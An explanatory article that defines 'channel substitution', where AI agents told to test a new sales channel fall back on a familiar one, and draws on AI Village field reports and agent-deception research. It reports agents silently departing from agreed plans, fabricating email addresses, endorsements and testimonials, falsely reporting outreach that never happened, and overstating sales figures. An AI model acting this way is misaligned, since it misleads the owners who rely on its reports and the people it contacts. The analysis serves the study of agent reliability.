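# Channel substitution: when AI agents asked to test a new sales or marketing channel fall back on a familiar one

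## What channel substitution is

Channel substitution is a failure in which an AI agent, asked to test a new way of reaching customers, puts its effort into a familiar way instead. In an invented example, a small company sells booking software to dental clinics and has always found its customers by email. The owner wants to know whether phone sales would work too, so she tells an agent to spend two weeks testing them. The agent makes six calls, sends 400 emails and reports nine new customers.

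All nine customers came from the emails. The owner has some new revenue but knows little more about phone sales than she did two weeks earlier. If the report doesn't say where the customers came from, she may be worse off than before, because she may believe phone calls brought them in.

### Agents, channels and pilots

Here, an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or code, over many steps and with little human input. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, uses similar criteria, requiring that a system make consequential decisions without continuous user input and change things through its tools as well as converse. One example is the AI Village, a public project that gives leading models open-ended goals. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes agents that each have a computer, internet access,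 a Google workspace and a shared group chat, and that spend 20 to 80 hours on a goal.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user who delegates a task also gives the agent discretion over how to do it, because the instruction is less specific than the work it requires. The agent interprets the request, chooses its actions, and then decides what to tell the user about them.

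A channel is a route by which a seller reaches buyers, such as email, phone, paid advertising, a forum or a physical shop. Saylor Academy's *Using Marketing Channels to Create Value for Customers* puts the weight on where the purchase happens, and defines a channel as the avenue through which a seller makes a product available. People who advise start-ups tend to use the word more broadly. Mares, in *Strategize, Test, Measure*, works from a list of 19 channels, public relations among them. The broad sense is the useful one here, since the question is where an agent spends its effort. (Marketing researchers also use "substitution" for something else: Wang and Goldfarb (2018), in *Online Versus Offline Stores*, ask whether a seller's online and physical stores help each other or replace each other. That concerns where shoppers go.)

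A pilot is a limited trial to learn whether a channel works, regardless of how much it sells. The target channel is the untried channel that the pilot tests. The fallback channel is the familiar, easier or already-working channel that the agent uses instead. The pilot brief is the written instruction that sets out what to test, how much, for how long and what to report.

*Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review for the UK Cabinet Office, calls a policy pilot a "test run" whose results should influence the final policy. Jowell concludes that a pilot that exposes a bad policy is a success, since it may have averted a larger and more expensive embarrassment, and that nobody should press for good news from a pilot. Jowell drew on a literature review, a survey of nine departments and interviews with civil servants and ministers, so this is considered advice rather than measurement. It concerns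 public policy, but the logic seems to carry over to sales.

Mares, who co-wrote the start-up manual *Traction*, makes a similar argument about channels. During a test, the firm wants rough answers about what a customer costs through the channel, how many customers the channel could supply, and whether they are customers the firm wants. It isn't yet trying to win many customers, so it can run four adverts rather than forty.

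The two-week pilot in the example was meant to answer those questions for the phone. The 400 emails answered them for email, where the owner already had a fair idea of the answers. She could have sent those emails at any time without a pilot.

Such an answer can be very useful later. Mares tells the story of Mint, a personal-finance site that tried several channels cheaply and then concentrated on blogs, which brought its first 40,000 customers. When blogs stopped bringing in new customers, the company repeated the process and moved to public relations, and within six months of launch it had a million users. This is one success story from an author with a method to promote, and it can't show that the testing caused the growth. But it does illustrate that a seller most needs to know about a second channel when the first stops working.

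A small firm might need nine customers more than a clear answer about the new channel. In that case, the owner should be the one who decides to give up the test, and she can only decide if somebody asks her.

### The definition

Channel substitution means moving a pilot's effort from the target channel to a fallback channel without permission, so that the target channel doesn't get a proper test. Four conditions have to hold together:

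1. The pilot brief names a channel as the thing to test.
2. The agent puts effort into another channel.
3. The target channel gets less exposure than a verdict needs.
4. Nobody with authority over the pilot has agreed to the change.

Exposure is how much of the target channel the intended audience received, for example calls made or adverts shown. Spending three days polishing a call script does not increase it. The exposure needed to judge a channel depends on how often the channel produces a sale, but six calls are too few on almost any assumption. If one call in fifty wins a customer, six calls will win none about 89% of the time.

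If the owner had asked only for more customers and named no channel, an agent that picked email over phone would be making an ordinary choice about where to spend its time. The choice might be poor, but it wouldn't spoil a test, because the owner hadn't ordered one. A large literature on exploration and exploitation (trying options to learn about them versus using the option that looks best so far) deals with choices like this.

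Without the effort on another channel, the agent would just make six calls and then stall. Stalling is a common complaint. Mittal and colleagues sorted 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit into 23 categories, and the largest, at 15.4%, was agents that keep running without making progress. The owner would still learn nothing about phone sales, but she would be more likely to notice without the nine customers to distract her.

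Under the exposure condition, an agent that makes all 300 calls in the brief and also sends 400 emails has not substituted channels, because it has still tested phone sales. The owner may well object to the emails, and if the same clinics got both, she'll have trouble working out which of the two sold the software. Mittal and colleagues classify this kind of work outside the task as unsanctioned scope expansion.

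Permission is on the list because plans can change for good reasons. If the owner hears on day three that clinics don't pick up and tells the agent to go back to email, the phone test is as incomplete as in the original example, but she knows this and chose it. She can also give permission in advance by writing in the brief that the agent should return to email if fewer than one clinic in ten answers.

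Anyone with the brief, a log of the agent's actions and a record of what the owner agreed to can check the listed conditions without knowing the agent's intent.

Channel substitution also differs from goal drift, the broader term in research on agents. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, defines it as a tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instruction. Some channel substitution will fit that description. But an agent may start emailing in the first hour, without any drift, and it may keep trying to win customers while it neglects the test.

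So evidence that agents stick to their goals offers limited reassurance about channel substitution. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents in a simulated stock-trading job were good at continuing to maximise profit under pressure to do otherwise, but they often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. An agent that keeps maximising profit could still substitute channels, and might be more likely to.

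### Partial, complete, disclosed and silent

Substitution is complete when the target channel gets no exposure, and partial when it gets some but too little. The agent in the example made six calls, so its substitution was partial. This is probably more awkward for the owner than complete substitution, because she might treat six calls without a sale as a result and conclude that dental clinics don't buy over the phone. She would be less likely to conclude that if the agent had made no calls.

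Substitution is disclosed when a reader of the agent's report can tell that the target channel got less effort than planned and where the rest of the effort went. An agent testing phone sales discloses the switch if it writes, "I made six calls, then switched to email, which brought nine customers." If it writes only "Two weeks of outreach brought nine customers," the substitution is silent, even though the statement is true. Disclosure doesn't make the pilot a valid test, but it lets the owner run it again. After a silent substitution, she may hire a phone team because of the nine customers, or she may later see that the calls brought in no one and rule out phone sales as already tried.

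Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, offer a formal way to describe the gap between work and report. Write g for the user's goal, τ for the full record of what the agent did, and R for its final report. The function Φ takes the value 1 if the record or the report shows success at the goal, and 0 if it shows failure. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

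In words, the report looks like success and the record shows failure. "Deception" implies no malice here; the definition only compares the two.

If g is "find out whether phone sales work", the silent report passes for a successful test, but the log contains six calls, so the inequality holds. If g is "win customers", both sides equal 1 and the same report is honest. The report's honesty therefore depends on whether the brief named a channel to test.

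The same researchers may have come closest to measuring silent substitution. In one set of tasks, they asked the agent to answer a question from a particular file but disabled its ability to read files of that type. In the same folder they left a decoy with a related name, a readable format and content that appeared to answer the question. An agent that admitted using the decoy counted as honest. Across 11 models, agents answered from the decoy without admitting it in 53.64% of cases on average, ranging from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to 90% for GLM-4.5.

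The parallel with a channel pilot is fairly close, since the agent replaces what the user named with something handier and doesn't say so. But the 53.64% figure is not an estimate of how often agents substitute channels. An agent can't proceed with an unreadable file, whereas it can usually make phone calls, even if they are slower or more awkward than email. The tasks were also simple reading jobs rather than two-week projects, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

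The 400 emails also resemble a case in which a coding agent did real work but put it in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to a new branch of the project, but the change request the user cared about tracked a different branch.

Users complain about similar failures. Among the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, 13.0% involved ignoring an explicit instruction, 11.5% departing from an agreed plan, and 10.3% reporting actions that the agent never took. In the researchers' paraphrase, one user approves the plan and "then it [the agent] quietly does something else". These percentages are shares of complaints, many from coding forums, and not failure rates. In the researchers' survey of 73 experienced users,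 the number of participants who had met a failure did not correlate with how often it came up on Reddit. Participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. There is some sign of improvement, since the group of failures that covers ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.43% of reports to 20.65% between January 2025 and June 2026.

### What doesn't count

Stopping a pilot early is not channel substitution if the agent already has enough evidence to judge the channel. Suppose the brief asks for up to 300 calls, and after 200 no clinic has been willing to hear a price. If that is enough for a verdict, the agent can report the result and stop, and any emails it sends afterwards don't affect the test. Jowell warns that early results can mislead and that a pilot should run its course, so six refusals don't justify stopping.

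A pilot can fail to start without channel substitution. Tekofsky reports that certain OpenAI models in the AI Village neglected their assigned goals and worked on spreadsheets for weeks. An agent that did this during a two-week phone pilot would waste the time, but it wouldn't be replacing the phone with another channel, because a spreadsheet isn't a way to reach buyers.

It is also normal for one channel to support another. A receptionist may ask for an email before putting a call through to the dentist. Substitution depends on which channel carries the pitch to the buyer. If the agent uses the email to fix a time and makes the pitch on the call, the email is part of the phone test. The agent has substituted email for the phone if the email contains the pitch, the price and a sign-up link, and the call never takes place.

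### Hard examples

Suppose an agent is asked to test short videos by influencers and spends its first week sending 200 emails to influencers. The agent is still working on the video channel, because the emails are meant to recruit people to make videos for the intended audience. Counting only emails sent and videos made would wrongly suggest complete substitution. If no influencer replies, the pilot has failed to start, but the owner has learned something about how hard influencers are to recruit. The agent would be substituting email for video if it gave up on videos and began emailing potential buyers about the product.

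A ban is trickier. Suppose the brief says to test posts in a forum for dentists, and the forum bans the agent's account on the second day. The agent is hardly to blame for the low exposure that follows, and the ban is a finding about the channel. Jowell distinguishes pilots of whether a policy works from pilots of how to deliver it, and the owner learns something about delivery from a ban. But the agent still needs permission to spend the other twelve days on a newsletter. If it switches without asking, it has substituted one channel for another, and if it reports the switch frankly at the end, the substitution is disclosed. Opening a second account to get round the ban would be a different offence, because the agent would still be working on the forum.

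Suppose a brief reads "get customers, perhaps try TikTok", and the agent emails for two weeks and never opens TikTok. This isn't channel substitution, because the stated aim is customers and "perhaps" makes TikTok a suggestion. Arguably, though, the owner obviously hoped to learn something about TikTok, and a good employee would have noticed. Anthropic wants its Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. This is one developer's standard for its own models, not evidence of what agents do, but it seems right for this case. The agent should have asked, or at least reported that TikTok remains untested, though the main fault lies in the brief.

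In the easiest of these cases, the agent can't get its phone tool to work, says so on the first day, and asks whether to use email instead. If the owner agrees, she has authorised the change. If she says no, the agent waits or repairs the tool. Similarly, under Anthropic's guidance, a model that can't find a sound way to make a user's tests pass should tell the user and not rig the code. The case is harder when the owner doesn't answer. If the agent sends 400 emails while it waits for permission, and the fortnight ends without a proper phone test, this is still substitution, though of the disclosed kind.

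No controlled study of channel substitution itself appears to exist, so the case for it rests on field reports, business simulations and research on how people and machines explore. Tekofsky describes field reports such as those from the AI Village as existence proofs. They can show that agents substitute channels, but not how often.

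## Documented cases of agents moving to easier channels

The AI Village is probably the richest public source of field reports on this question, because its agents often have to find an audience among strangers. It is run by AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities. Staff give the agents a new goal every one to four weeks and mostly leave them to work. The Village opened in April 2025 with four agents working two hours a day, and had 27 agents working eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Kozobarich followed the daily runs as an outside observer, and she compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

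The agents keep only summaries of their work. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. A wrong conclusion can therefore stay in memory after the evidence against it has been dropped. The Village also has only one copy of each model, so Tekofsky cautions that a habit may come from that copy's accumulated memory rather than from the model itself. A company's sales agent might work alone and use accounts the company had already opened for it, so it would probably run into fewer obstacles than the Village agents.

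For each goal, AI Digest publishes a story of what happened, written by a Claude model, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. One of these stories has the wrong sales figures for three of the four agents. Where the stories and posts by staff disagree, the staff posts are the better source.

None of these cases is a clean example of channel substitution, because no agent was given the goal of testing a particular channel. The cases do show which channels the agents gave up on, what they moved to, and how they described the results.

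### A poverty campaign moves from Reddit to email

On 20 October 2025, a staff member told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can" and to work on nothing else, without naming a channel or an audience. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that the agents built an online tool that checks which benefits a person qualifies for. One working version covered six countries and more than 15 programmes.

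The agents then chose Reddit to find users for it. They wrote a separate message for each discussion group, added tracking codes to the links and set the launch for the afternoon of 27 October. When Grok 4, a model from xAI, tried to post, the network blocked it. Grok 4 asked for a human helper, but nobody came. The next morning a staff member warned that there might be no helpers, so several agents tried Reddit themselves. Reddit's security system stopped every attempt, including one to register a new account.

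Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then called for the agents to switch immediately and entirely to emailing charities and other non-governmental organisations. By the end of the day the agents had contacted more than 50 of them. Over the next two days they wrote to at least 20 more and sent follow-ups with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines.

The emails won no users for the tool. AI Digest reports zero responses in its headline, but its fuller account includes some automatic replies and a polite refusal from the charity Heifer International. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counts two refusals from Heifer, sent by different representatives to different agents.

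The agents understandably gave up on Reddit when they couldn't get in, but the switch to email also changed the audience. Reddit posts could have shown the tool to people who might claim benefits, whereas the emails asked organisations to adopt or promote it. Even a warm reply from a charity would have been little evidence of whether Reddit users wanted the tool.

The agents didn't test email much either. Some automatic replies gave a response time of up to five business days, but the goal ended three days after the agents sent the first emails.

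### A puzzle game starts with email

On 3 November 2025, the agents began their next goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* recounts that they built a version of Connections, a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups. They spent the first days getting it online and then a lot of time waiting. In the second week, after advice to stop waiting and make the game popular, they began emailing hospital wellness programmes, games media, schools and technology publications, and sent 120 to 150 emails over five days.

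The story includes no mention of the agents having tried and lost another marketing channel before email, which seems to have been their first choice. The case is therefore some evidence of which channels agents prefer, but little evidence of what they do when a channel fails.

The agents did shift within the channel, though, after noticing that 6 of 29 emails to technology and gaming addresses had bounced while all 60 to healthcare addresses had apparently arrived. They concluded that healthcare addresses were more reliable and adjusted their targeting accordingly. But the lack of a bounce shows only that a mail server accepted the message, not that the recipient is interested in a word puzzle. A games journalist with a less predictable address might be a much better prospect.

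By the end, the game had drawn about 25 visitors, who stayed for three minutes on average. The agents' analytics put the click-through rate on healthcare emails at 29%, compared with an industry norm of 1% to 5%. At that rate, all 60 emails would have produced about 17 clicks. The same analytics attributed 45% to 57% of traffic to email, or 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. Both figures could be right if some people clicked twice, but either way the campaign brought in only a dozen or so people.

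Meanwhile, the agents had neglected a channel inside the game. Until the final day, the button for sharing a result copied the player's score without a link, so friends who received it had no easy way to reach the game. The agents added the link with about an hour left and soon recorded a first visit from a shared link, but it was too late to learn whether players would spread the game.

### What the emails claimed

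Staff later found serious problems with the emails from both goals. Tekofsky reports that four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, well above the combined 180 to 220 in the two machine-written stories. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

That finding also casts doubt on the delivery figures for the puzzle game. The 60 healthcare emails and the 23 technology and gaming emails that didn't bounce add up to 83 apparent deliveries, already more than a few dozen. Some mail servers accept messages for addresses that don't exist, which may explain part of the gap.

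Most of the emails also contained false claims. After Heifer refused the benefits tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined it but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as social proof. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own refusal and understood it correctly. But its memory file held both the refusal and Sonnet's claim, and over dozens of emails it began writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. Kozobarich also quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

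The agents made up similar claims about the puzzle game, although no misread refusal had prompted them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user testimonials. Tekofsky notes that the agents generally took five to ten emails to start making false claims, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in its first. She found no stated intention to lie in their reasoning.

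Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 each sent seven emails. Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5 made up endorsements. Seven emails each are too few to compare the models with much confidence. But if false claims do build up as an agent keeps writing, they can build up further in a channel that allows hundreds of messages in a few days.

This would also make the results from the fallback channel unreliable. If the 400 emails in the dental example had included a false claim that a national chain of clinics already used the software, the owner would learn little about email from the nine new customers either, and some of them might want refunds.

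Staff responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people. That instruction bears on the fundraiser of April 2026.

### A merchandise contest and its Telegraph articles

From 26 June 2025, four agents each ran an online shop selling T-shirts, stickers and similar merchandise, competing to make the most profit. Partway through, they learned that they had no money for paid adverts. They then turned to free publicity, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*.

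OpenAI's o3 tried Reddit, where the automatic moderator removed every post. Hacker News, a technology forum, also locked it out. o3 also published three articles on Telegraph, a site that lets anyone publish immediately without verifying an email address. At least one of these articles disputed a discount that Claude Opus 4 was advertising, and didn't promote o3's own shop.

Opus 4 used Telegraph the most, publishing more than 25 articles there. One article's headline gave the exact evening hours when 47% of orders supposedly arrived, and other articles announced a "mystery discount". The story doesn't mention Opus 4 trying Reddit first, so only o3, which lost access to Reddit, clearly tried one channel, failed and moved to an easier one.

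Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered discounts and tried to recruit influencers. Its emails to them bounced because it had invented the domain, and its Google Ads campaign never launched. It still reported that it had sent outreach emails and had landing pages on Instagram and Google. According to Tekofsky, a fan wrote in to point out that none of this had happened. A shop owner who relied on the report could have concluded that T-shirts don't sell on Instagram, even though the agent had no landing page there.

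The machine-written story is also unreliable about sales. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the official results, which a staff member posted on 16 July after checking the agents' accounts at Printful, the company that printed and shipped the goods.

| Agent | Orders in the machine-written story | Orders in the staff count | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
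| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None, with no product listed | 4 | $106 | $22 |

The errors seem to come from the agents themselves. The staff member thought that Opus had misread the interface and that o3 and Gemini hadn't checked their orders recently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes two weeks of software bugs, then a race to list a T-shirt with one day left. The human editors correct this in their notes, writing that Gemini's shop had been open for 13 days by the end, the T-shirt went up with five days left, and most of the bugs were Gemini's own mistakes.

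Even staff figures need some care. In her review of the year, Tekofsky puts merchandise sales at $200, but the accounts add up to $979 in revenue and $255 in profit. She may have been rounding the profit.

These figures don't show whether the Telegraph articles worked, because there is no record of where each order came from. Opus won with 25 articles and about one order per article, while o3 had eight orders with only three articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had eight orders, and the story doesn't mention any articles by it. Village viewers often bought from the agents, and they could have found the shops without reading anything on Telegraph.

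### A quiz that needed an audience

In late January 2026, staff asked for a personality quiz that would tell people which Village agent they resembled. This goal is a little closer to a channel pilot because the assignment included promotion, but it still left the choice of channel open.

According to AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!*, the agents discovered on the second day that they had no access to social media. They centred their campaign on a discussion page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The first outsider to take the quiz told them that the page wasn't an intuitive place to find the quiz or report a result. A message to 37 newsletter subscribers brought no one to the quiz.

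One agent then joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, after a staff member completed the last step of its registration. An account there left six enthusiastic comments, and the agents worked hard on a reply. The quiz was for humans, and after five days only three or four outsiders had taken it. The GitHub page had 52 comments by then. The machine-written story nonetheless describes Moltbook as an unexpected success.

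As with Reddit in October, the agents looked for the obvious channel but couldn't use it. They instead used places where they could post and get a response, even if it came from another agent.

### The 2026 fundraiser

On 2 April 2026, a year after the Village opened, staff repeated its first goal by asking a team of agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible. The team chose Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that the campaign raised $510 from 17 donors over about three weeks.

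The first year's agents had raised $1,984, which Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* divides into $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Those agents had human viewers in their chat and a fairly active Twitter account, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran. They had divided the social platforms among themselves and given Reddit to o1, an OpenAI model. o1 was building a commenting record so it could post appeals later, but Reddit suspended it as a bot before it could post any. Staff then replaced o1 with o3, which mostly made images.

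Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that in 2026 the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. She links this to the previous week, when they had been interacting with agents outside the Village, and writes that they "continued in that spirit". On ClawPrint, a blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. These may not all have been about the fundraiser, but anyone judging the audience by the comment count would have been counting almost only Opus's comments.

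An appeal to AI agents may reach human users who can donate, and a supporter suggested asking agents to "tell your human". AI Digest's story also mentions a donor who turned out to have helped verify Gemini's account on Moltbook, but one such donor doesn't show that agent networks were a good way to reach people.

Agents may also fall back on familiar channels because of instructions rather than habit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which posts on the programmers' site Dev.to as gemini-3-1-pro, quotes a staff directive in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (2026): "No unsolicited outreach to humans." The directive also covered posting on websites that hadn't shown an interest in hearing from the agents. Gemini says it then cancelled a campaign on the IndieHackers forum and treated Hacker News and the EA Forum as off limits. It adds that moderators on another site, Hashnode, had deleted one of its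 posts, and that the team is concentrating on platforms that welcome agents or where the team already has a presence.

On this account, the staff closed off much of the human internet and the agents went where they could still post. The timing fits fairly well. On the campaign's first day, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed for donations on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective charity, which would be an unlikely place to start if the agents were acting only out of habit. Gemini's post about the directive gives a total of $205, and the campaign had reached $235 by 10 April, so the directive came within about a week. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), a later post by gemini-3-1-pro, still cites the directive.

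The agents also underused some of the permitted ways to reach humans, so obedience doesn't fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.4 could post on Twitter, where it gained barely ten followers. It could also have opened a YouTube channel from the start, but assumed it couldn't until a human supporter told it otherwise. Twelve days into the campaign, staff introduced a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach. The tool was of limited help because a bug lost the first day's requests and later approvals were slow.

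Kozobarich reaches a similar view of the agents' choices. She accepts that the rules and the agents' hesitancy about opening social media accounts made outreach harder, but she found that the agents put more effort into proving the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors. Worried that people wouldn't trust an AI-run fundraiser, they built and publicised elaborate ways to check where the money went. These checks may help donors who have already found the page, but they don't bring anyone to it.

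The rule probably explains why the agents left the human forums, and habit may help explain why they spent so much effort on agent networks instead of Twitter or YouTube. The January quiz suggests that the habit, if it is one, goes back further than a single week. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the campaign, either without the rule or without the week of talking to other agents.

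It's also unclear how much of the shortfall from 2025 came from the agents' switch to promoting the fundraiser to AIs. After staff urged them to do more than post links, the agents made two YouTube videos, two games and a live question-and-answer page for donors, but donations came in no faster. The total rose by about $300 in the first twelve days and $210 in the last ten. Tekofsky attributes the shortfall mainly to weaker human interest, because viewers could no longer join the chat and an AI-run fundraiser had lost some of its novelty.

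The agents openly said they had changed platforms, but they misjudged how well they had done. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, announced that the team had beaten the previous year's benchmark of $232. That figure was the amount on one agent's donation page, and the team's $235 was about 12% of the previous year's real total. Staff corrected the mistake four days later.

### Scoring the cases

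The table compares each case with the four conditions for channel substitution. It lists o3 and Opus 4 separately because they behaved differently in the merchandise contest.

| Case | Brief named a channel to test | Effort moved to another channel | First channel got too little exposure | Nobody in charge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty campaign | No | Yes, from Reddit to email | Yes, no posts | Yes, but the goal left the choice to the agents |
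| Puzzle game | No | No earlier channel on record | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Merchandise, o3 | No | Yes, from Reddit to Telegraph | Yes, Reddit removed every post | Yes, but the goal left the choice to the agent |
| Merchandise, Opus 4 | No | No earlier channel on record | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Quiz | No | Yes, from social media to GitHub, a newsletter and Moltbook | Yes, no access | Partly, since staff helped with Moltbook |
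| Fundraiser | No | Yes, from human forums to agent networks | Probably | No, staff ordered the agents off the forums |

No case meets the first condition, and this also weakens the fourth, because an agent that makes its own marketing plan doesn't need permission to change it. The poverty campaign and o3's shop come closest, since they would have met all four conditions if the staff had asked for a test of Reddit. o1's work on Reddit in 2025 also comes close, but other agents assigned it the channel, and it seems to have stayed with Reddit until the site suspended it.

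The switches were also fairly open. Gemini 2.5 Pro announced the move to email in a chat that staff could read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the fundraiser's new direction in public, so these cases offer little evidence of silent substitution. But the reports were wrong about other things, such as how many orders had come in, what a charity had said about the tool, and whether a campaign had run at all. An owner who learned about the switch could still be misled about how well the new channel had worked.

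The fundraiser gives some reason to think the agents would have stuck to a named channel, because they cancelled posts when staff gave them a clear rule. But making a test the whole point of a goal doesn't guarantee a usable one. When staff asked the Village to run an experiment on human subjects, Tekofsky reports that the agents recruited 39 people for a design with no control condition. Different wording also wouldn't have got the agents past Reddit's block. If asked to test Reddit, they should have reported the block and asked what to do next. Grok 4 did ask for a human to help it post, but when staff said that help might not come, the agents decided among themselves to use email.

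## Familiar channels and accessible channels

The AI Village agents emailed charities, a task they had probably seen many times in training. They also had working email from the first day, whereas Reddit had blocked them.

Agents may end up using email because it is familiar or because it is accessible. If familiarity is the cause, training has made the agent more likely to produce emails, posts and articles than to take other marketing actions, so it tends to choose them whatever the brief says. If access is the cause, the agent would use the target channel, but something prevents it.

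Familiarity and lack of access call for different remedies. If the agent emails only because it can't make calls, the owner of the dental software can pay for a phone tool and expect calls. An agent that emails out of familiarity may leave the tool mostly idle and go on emailing.

### The familiarity argument

The argument needs three premises:

1. Training text and practice tasks contain some marketing actions, such as writing emails, far more often than others, such as pitching by phone.
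2. When several actions would do, a model is likelier to take one that was common in its training.
3. A brief that names a different action only partly overrides this tendency.

If all of these hold, an agent will put some of a phone pilot's effort into email even when calling is just as easy.

Nobody seems to have counted marketing actions in training data, and developers rarely disclose what the data contains. The claim is still plausible, because a sales email is already text, while a phone pitch becomes text only if somebody transcribes it.

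But the amount of text may be a poor guide to what a model does. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) point out that Python did not have the most contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub until 2024. They argue that an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than models produce, and suspect that model developers favour Python when choosing the data or in later training. A preference for email could similarly come from the practice tasks, since a developer can simulate an inbox more easily than a conversation with a receptionist.

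### What models choose when the choice is open

The evidence that models have strong defaults is better. Twist and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, to write the first code for five projects, such as a trading platform that has to respond very fast. They picked projects for which they considered Python a poor choice because it runs slowly and handles parallel work badly. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a faster language that suits such work.

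The researchers then asked the same models to list the best languages for each project. The model's top recommendation matched its most-used language for the project in only 7 of 40 cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked C++ first for the trading platform and Python fifth, but it had written all 100 versions in Python. So the models could often identify a better option but didn't use it. Similarly, an agent might be able to explain why dental clinics respond better to calls, and then send them emails.

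Some of this may be sensible. Python is quick to write and easy to read, which may be what a person wants from a first draft. Email is also a reasonable default for a small firm because it is cheap and reaches many people.

Programming languages differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell whether a model chooses one out of habit or judgement. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed most of the differences between the options. They grouped 50 APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another's services, into ten sets of five that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. Seven models answered 100 queries per set. Models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, so each query ran five times with the order of the APIs rotated.

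All five APIs in a set were equally easy to call, and an unbiased model would choose each one 20% of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measured the departure from an even split as

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to API i. The measure is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same API. Averages across the ten sets ranged from 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.370 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model would score 0.370 if it chose one API 57% of the time and divided the rest evenly among the other four.

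They also tested directly whether exposure in training produces a preference, by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million more tokens (fragments of words) of text full of details about one API. The model chose that API 0.6% of the time before the extra training, 12.2% a third of the way through, and 12.8% at the end.

This is the best evidence that common actions become likely ones, because the researchers changed only the training. But even after heavy exposure, the API's share stayed below the 20% that an even split would give it. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the query, though the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

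Familiarity is much harder to isolate outside a controlled setting. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended prompts in real software projects, none of which named a tool. The agent's most common answer was to build the feature itself. When asked for feature flags, which switch parts of a program on and off, it wrote its own system instead of recommending a vendor such as LaunchDarkly. Amplifying's follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, examined 810 picks by a newer Claude model and found that it chose vendors less often than any earlier model.

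A coding agent has practised writing code more than anything else, so familiarity predicts this result. Access predicts it too, because code the agent writes itself needs no account or credit card. The agent's own code may also sometimes be the better solution. Amplifying, the company that published both studies, warns that it can't separate a tool's quality from how often the tool appears in training text.

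*IDEAFix* (2026), a study of how to get more creative ideas out of language models, found that the models' ideas leaned heavily towards digital and technological solutions. The study didn't cover sales channels, but a model with that leaning might overlook a phone line or a shop counter.

A second agent from another company might not help either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises research in which different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini and the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and largest Qwen models tended to favour the same APIs.

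### How far a brief overrides the default

These experiments mostly left the choice to the model, and Twist and colleagues dropped every test task that mentioned a programming language. If a user asks for Rust, a model will probably write Rust. The results therefore apply better to the Village's open goals than to a pilot brief that names the phone as the channel to test.

In some of the follow-up tests, Twist and colleagues varied what the prompt told two models about using libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. The models favoured the same few libraries whether the prompt required an outside library, allowed one or didn't mention them. When the prompt told them to use only Python's standard library unless strictly necessary, they used outside libraries much less but still used some.

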